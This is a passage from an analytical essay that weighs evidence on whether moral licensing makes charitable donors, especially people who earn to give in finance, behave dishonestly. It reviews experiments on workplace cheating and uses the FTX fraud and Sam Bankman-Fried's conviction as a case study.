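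Rotella and colleagues put the average effect of an intended good deed at 0.53, the highest for any kind of deed they looked at, but this came from only five effects and they didn't correct it for publication bias. Donnelly's review also mentions an experiment in which people who expected to give to charity cheated more beforehand, which is much closer to a donor's situation than racial bias is. Still, agreeing to a blood drive takes a second, while a trader who plans to give away a fortune at 50 may think about that plan every day or hardly at all, and no experiment has tested either case.

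Public pledges are harder to assess. If licensing needs an audience, announcing a pledge, as MacAskill and 80,000 Hours have both suggested, might create the conditions for it. *How we use good deeds to justify immoral behaviour* (Babu, 2018) reports some evidence for the opposite view, that private giving licenses bad behaviour and public giving doesn't. Even on Rotella's account, licensing requires the same people to see both the good deed and the later lapse, because a new observer hasn't yet formed a good impression of the person. A donor who pledges in front of other effective altruists and then bullies a junior trader has two different audiences. The critics would have a stronger case where colleagues know about the donations and also see the bullying.

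People who commit fraud try to make sure that nobody sees, so the most relevant estimate for secretly moving clients' money seems to be the one for unobserved people, which is about zero. Rotella and colleagues also expect licensing to produce only slight lapses, and remark that people won't steal a car after donating to charity. A serious crime would destroy the good reputation that, on their account, lets people lapse without much harm to their standing. They cite a 2022 study by Bahník and Vranka that found no evidence of licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task, and taking a bribe is closer to financial crime than most of what psychologists measure.

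Two other results from Rotella and colleagues help the critics. They found no significant difference in the licensing effect between ambiguous acts and clearly wrong ones, such as cheating for more money, although Merritt and colleagues had expected one. They also found effects of about the same size whether or not the good deed and the later act belonged to the same area of life. So it is a weak defence of earning to give that donating malaria nets is unrelated to bookkeeping.

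MacAskill used a result about cheating by green shoppers to argue against ethical shopping. According to Ferguson and colleagues, a later team failed to replicate it. Discarding the result would remove one of his arguments against Fairtrade coffee, along with a precedent his critics could cite for donors behaving dishonestly.

### Evidence from everyday life

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that moral licensing exists, citing the failed replication and Kuper and Bott. The writer also says that the unusually virtuous people they know tend to be good in other ways, and that it is hard to think of real philanthropists other than Bankman-Fried who were secretly villains.

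This is reasonable evidence against a licensing effect strong enough to make generous people worse than everyone else, but not against a modest one. People who give a lot may be kinder and more honest to begin with, so they could still be better than average even if giving made them slightly worse. The writer can't see how the same friends would have behaved if they had given nothing. Friends also notice kindness much more easily than falsified accounts.

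The writer also discusses a study by Hofmann and colleagues that contacted more than 1,000 people five times a day and asked about recent good and bad deeds. People who reported a good deed were somewhat less likely to report another later that day. The writer suggests that people plan many of their good deeds, so someone who has already done the one they planned has none left to report. This explanation is plausible, and in any case doing one fewer favour is very different from cheating a client.

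Several people told the writer that they would like to donate a kidney but worried that moral licensing would make them worse in other ways. This suggests that telling people about moral licensing can put them off doing good, though it doesn't show whether they were right to worry.

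## Evidence from workplaces and from the FTX fraud

### Workers whose employer gives to charity

*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), by the University of Chicago economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni, reports the field experiment closest to earning to give. List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, without telling them they were in a study. According to Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad* (2018), the job was to transcribe images of short German texts. Workers got 10% of their pay in advance and the rest once they had either transcribed the texts or reported them as illegible. They could cheat by keeping the advance and doing no work, or by calling readable texts illegible.

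Some workers also read that the employer would give money to UNICEF's education programmes, and they were 20% more likely to cheat than workers who didn't read this. If 20 in every 100 workers would have cheated anyway, 24 would cheat after reading about the donation. The journal version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, published in 2021, covers more than 1,500 workers and reports a 24% increase.

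Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports that the number of cheats rose by 30% when the employer's message described the gift as made on behalf of the workers. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2022) notes that the main results were statistically significant only with that wording. The licensing argument predicts this difference, since people should get more moral credit from a gift that feels like their own, but the finding still depends on a single phrase.

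Some workers may have cheated to raise money for UNICEF, rather than because of licensing. Nautilus compares the workers to Robin Hood, because the employer donated for every job that a worker either completed or marked illegible, so falsely marking a text illegible still raised money. This motive wouldn't explain why other workers simply kept the advance.

The experiment differs from earning to give because the employer chose and paid for the gift, whereas people who earn to give choose to donate their own money, often for years. Gneezy and colleagues' work on costly giving suggests that a gift is especially likely to license cheating when it costs the worker nothing. A second experiment by List and Momeni was closer to earning to give, because the employer cut workers' pay and gave more to charity. Chicago Booth reports that cheating rose by 25% when 5% of the wage went to charity and by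 53% when 29% did. However, these workers hadn't volunteered for a pay cut and may have cheated because they resented it.

Burbano and Chiles got the opposite result with 3,907 workers on the same marketplace. They hired the workers to fill in contact forms on five interior designers' websites. The researchers secretly owned the sites, so they could see who had done the work. Workers could also earn a bonus by phoning the designers and surveying them, but nobody answered the calls, so every claim to have completed a survey was false. About 20% of workers skipped at least one form and 8% claimed a false bonus. Workers who had read that the company gave 5% of its profits to good causes were a few percentage points less likely to commit either form of cheating. Burbano and Chiles think that people behave better towards an employer whose values they share, and that licensing occurs only when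 workers see the good deed as their own.

### How donors behave at work

Burbano and Chiles also asked the workers how much they volunteered and gave to charity. Those who scored at or above the median were three percentage points more likely to skip forms and four points more likely to claim a false bonus, even after controlling for income, education and several other characteristics. This is probably the best evidence from real work to support critics of earning to give.

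The workers answered these questions after finishing the job, so some may have exaggerated their generosity to feel better about having cheated. Burbano and Chiles therefore surveyed them again four months later, under a different employer's name. About half replied, and the pattern held. But people who lie to an employer may also lie about giving to charity, and the researchers couldn't rule this out. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reported an earlier experiment with 697 workers that found a similar pattern and had the same weakness.

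The measure of generosity was also crude. It added a volunteering score and a donating score, each from one to four, and a total of at least five counted as generous. Someone who volunteered often but gave no money would have qualified.

Portland State University's *Doing Good, Staying Honest* found no licensing among donors in a laboratory experiment where taxpayers could donate to charity and also had a chance to cheat on their taxes. The researchers expected donors to feel entitled to cheat a little, but the donors stayed honest, even if they thought the tax system was unfair. Participants chose whether to donate, so the donors may have been more honest to begin with.

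People's reasons for doing good may also matter. Chicago Booth describes research by Sam Yam and three colleagues, who surveyed managers and their subordinates in China and the United States. Helping colleagues made employees feel entitled only if they helped because of outside pressure, for example to avoid criticism. Those who felt entitled were more likely to misbehave, for instance by taking things from the office. If the same is true of donating, people who give because they care about the cause are less likely to feel entitled to misbehave than people who give because everyone around them does. That would be another reason to doubt MacAskill's suggestion of a public pledge, since a pledge adds outside pressure.

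No study appears to have compared workplace misconduct by people who earn to give, or who have pledged part of their pay, with misconduct by colleagues who don't donate.

### Whether banking makes people dishonest

If people who earn to give in finance do behave badly, the industry might be to blame rather than the donations. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this with about 200 bank employees. In the main experiment, 128 employees of a large international bank tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, earning up to $20 for each winning toss. Beforehand, half of them answered questions about their jobs and the other half about everyday life. The group asked about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The group asked about their jobs reported 58.2%, as if they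 had turned about 16% of their losing tosses into wins.

The South China Morning Post reported that 80 employees from other financial institutions behaved much like those at the first bank. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs made no significant difference. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal says the key question is whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts dishonest people. The experiment supports the first answer, because the researchers decided at random which bankers to remind of their work.

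The result may not hold for banking in general. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and reported in 2019 that reminding them of their jobs did not significantly increase cheating. The original team replied that the banks willing to take part in the new study might have been unusually honest. That could explain the difference, but the bank in the original study might also have been unusually honest.

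Even if the original finding is right, it supports David Brooks's worry about the influence of colleagues, not licensing. To test licensing directly, researchers could run a similar experiment with bank employees who donate regularly, reminding half of them of their donations and checking whether that half reported more winning tosses than the other.

### Misconduct at charities

Moral licensing theory also applies to graduates who choose charity work over earning to give, because charity workers do good deeds too. Nautilus discusses three British scandals that came to light or resurfaced in early 2018. Oxfam executives had visited prostitutes while delivering aid in Haiti after the earthquake. Two former Save the Children executives left their posts at other charities over allegations that they had harassed or bullied junior women. The Presidents Club, which raised money for children's hospitals,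 closed after the Financial Times exposed sexual misconduct at its men-only annual dinner.

Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School and a co-author of the 2010 review by Merritt and colleagues, told Nautilus that charities aren't "any more vulnerable" to licensing than other organisations. He thinks people can find a licence almost anywhere, because they make much of very small virtues. He added that one could argue charity workers don't have to look as hard for one.

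If Effron is right, staying out of finance wouldn't prevent moral licensing, though it might change the kind of misconduct that results. A trader can lose clients' money, while an aid worker has power over people who depend on aid. Three scandals can't show that charity workers behave worse than anyone else, or that their good work contributed to the misconduct.

### What happened at FTX

Bankman-Fried started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017, and in 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. Gary Wang, who co-founded both companies, testified that FTX's software let Alameda withdraw more money than it had in its account. The excess came from other customers' deposits. In June 2022, after cryptocurrency prices crashed and lenders wanted their money back, Alameda repaid them with customers' money. That November, customers rushed to withdraw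 their deposits. FTX was about $8 billion short and filed for bankruptcy.

After the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence on 12 June 2026 and refused him a new trial (McGreevy, 2026, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*). The judges were unanimous and called the evidence "conservatively stated, robust" (Hoffman, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Pardon Desperation Deepens as Second Circuit Denies Appeal*). They also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion and found his claim that he could have repaid customers irrelevant (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*). He had applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

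### Four explanations of the fraud

The dates fit licensing only loosely. Bankman-Fried gave away about half his pay as a trader at Jane Street, before he started either company, so he could have felt he had earned some moral credit. But Alameda got its special access to customers' money in 2019, according to Wang, whereas the FTX Foundation made most of its large grants in 2022. Those grants can't have licensed the early misconduct unless planning to give was enough to license it. In June 2022, Bankman-Fried signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, and Alameda repaid its lenders with customers' money. The crash in prices is a simpler explanation of that timing than licensing.

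The best evidence that Bankman-Fried reasoned that the end justified the means comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian, didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view, and thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most utility. If this is accurate, he didn't need moral credit to justify the fraud. But Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. Even if he did reject the rule against stealing, it doesn't follow that he stole for the sake of charity. Some of the customers' money went on property in the Bahamas, including a penthouse that cost about $30 million, which is hard to justify as a way of helping the poor.

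MacAskill thinks drift and self-deception explain the fraud better than careful calculation does. He draws on *Why They Do It* (2016), for which Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed dozens of executives who had committed financial crimes. Soltes found that few had carefully weighed the pros and cons. Many had acted on intuition and hardly felt that they were doing harm, partly because they never met their victims. A few days after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried similarly told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that each decision had seemed fine and that he hadn't realised how much they added up to. But he had obvious reasons to say so, and the jury didn't believe that he had acted in good faith.

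Ryan Carey, a researcher long involved in effective altruism, has objected to MacAskill's account, and Ellison's testimony is hard to reconcile with it. Besides describing Bankman-Fried's views on stealing, she said that when a lender asked about Alameda's finances in June 2022, she prepared seven versions of the balance sheet and he chose one that hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX. This concealment was deliberate, but people can drift into taking money and start to plan carefully only when they have to hide it, so MacAskill could still be right about how the fraud began.

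Self-deception doesn't rule out licensing either. Someone who has given away half their pay may find it easier to believe that they are only borrowing customers' money. If so, moral credentials would be one cause of the self-deception. But people who give nothing to charity deceive themselves in the same way, and Soltes's explanation doesn't depend on donations.

The last possibility is that Bankman-Fried never cared much about ethics and used it to win people's trust. The main evidence is that he told Piper, in the same exchange, that the ethics was mostly a front. If he meant that he had never cared about doing good, his donations probably did little to make him feel moral, although they could still have made customers and journalists less suspicious. But he was giving away much of his salary years before he had a company to promote, which makes it less likely that he gave only to win trust.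 If he was disowning only his earlier objection to doing wrong for the greater good, as Eden Lin thinks, the exchange instead supports the view that he deliberately reasoned his way into the fraud, which fits Ellison's testimony.

Deliberate reasoning has the most direct evidence of the four explanations. Drift explains some things that deliberate reasoning doesn't, such as FTX's chaotic accounts. The case for licensing rests mainly on Sam Bankman-Fried having been both a donor and a fraudster.

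### Why one case can't show licensing

Nobody knows what Bankman-Fried would have done if he had run the same companies and given nothing away. Other cryptocurrency founders who weren't known for earning to give also committed fraud. Alex Mashinsky of the lender Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform Labs both pleaded guilty to fraud after their companies collapsed in 2022. Critics also noticed Bankman-Fried because he was caught, and they don't write essays about moral licensing when donors run honest companies.

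One fraud is weak evidence of moral licensing. Suppose that 200 donors run large financial companies and that each has a 1% chance of committing a serious fraud during their career. The chance that at least one of them does is 87%. If licensing raised each donor's risk to 1.5%, that chance would be 95%, so at least one fraud is almost as likely without licensing as with it. With far fewer donors, a fraud would be stronger evidence, but it would still be at most 1.5 times as likely with licensing as without.

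A large group of donors would be more informative. After FTX collapsed, Ben West looked into about 200 billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge. His *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories* found that 25% had been accused of financial misconduct and 10% had been convicted, on a broad definition of conviction. By comparison, *YCombinator fraud rates* estimates that 1–2% of companies backed by the start-up investor YCombinator and worth at least $100 million have faced serious allegations of fraud.

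These figures aren't really comparable, because billionaires may have had decades in business and owned many companies, while most of the start-ups are young. A lawyer who commented on West's post also objected that West had counted some civil judgments as convictions, and that about 8% of American adults have a felony conviction. Most of those felonies presumably have nothing to do with finance, so a better comparison would be with billionaires of similar age and wealth, in the same industries, who haven't signed the pledge. Even then, people with something to hide might be more likely to sign, because a reputation for generosity is useful to them. Researchers would also need to know whether the misconduct came before or after the pledge.
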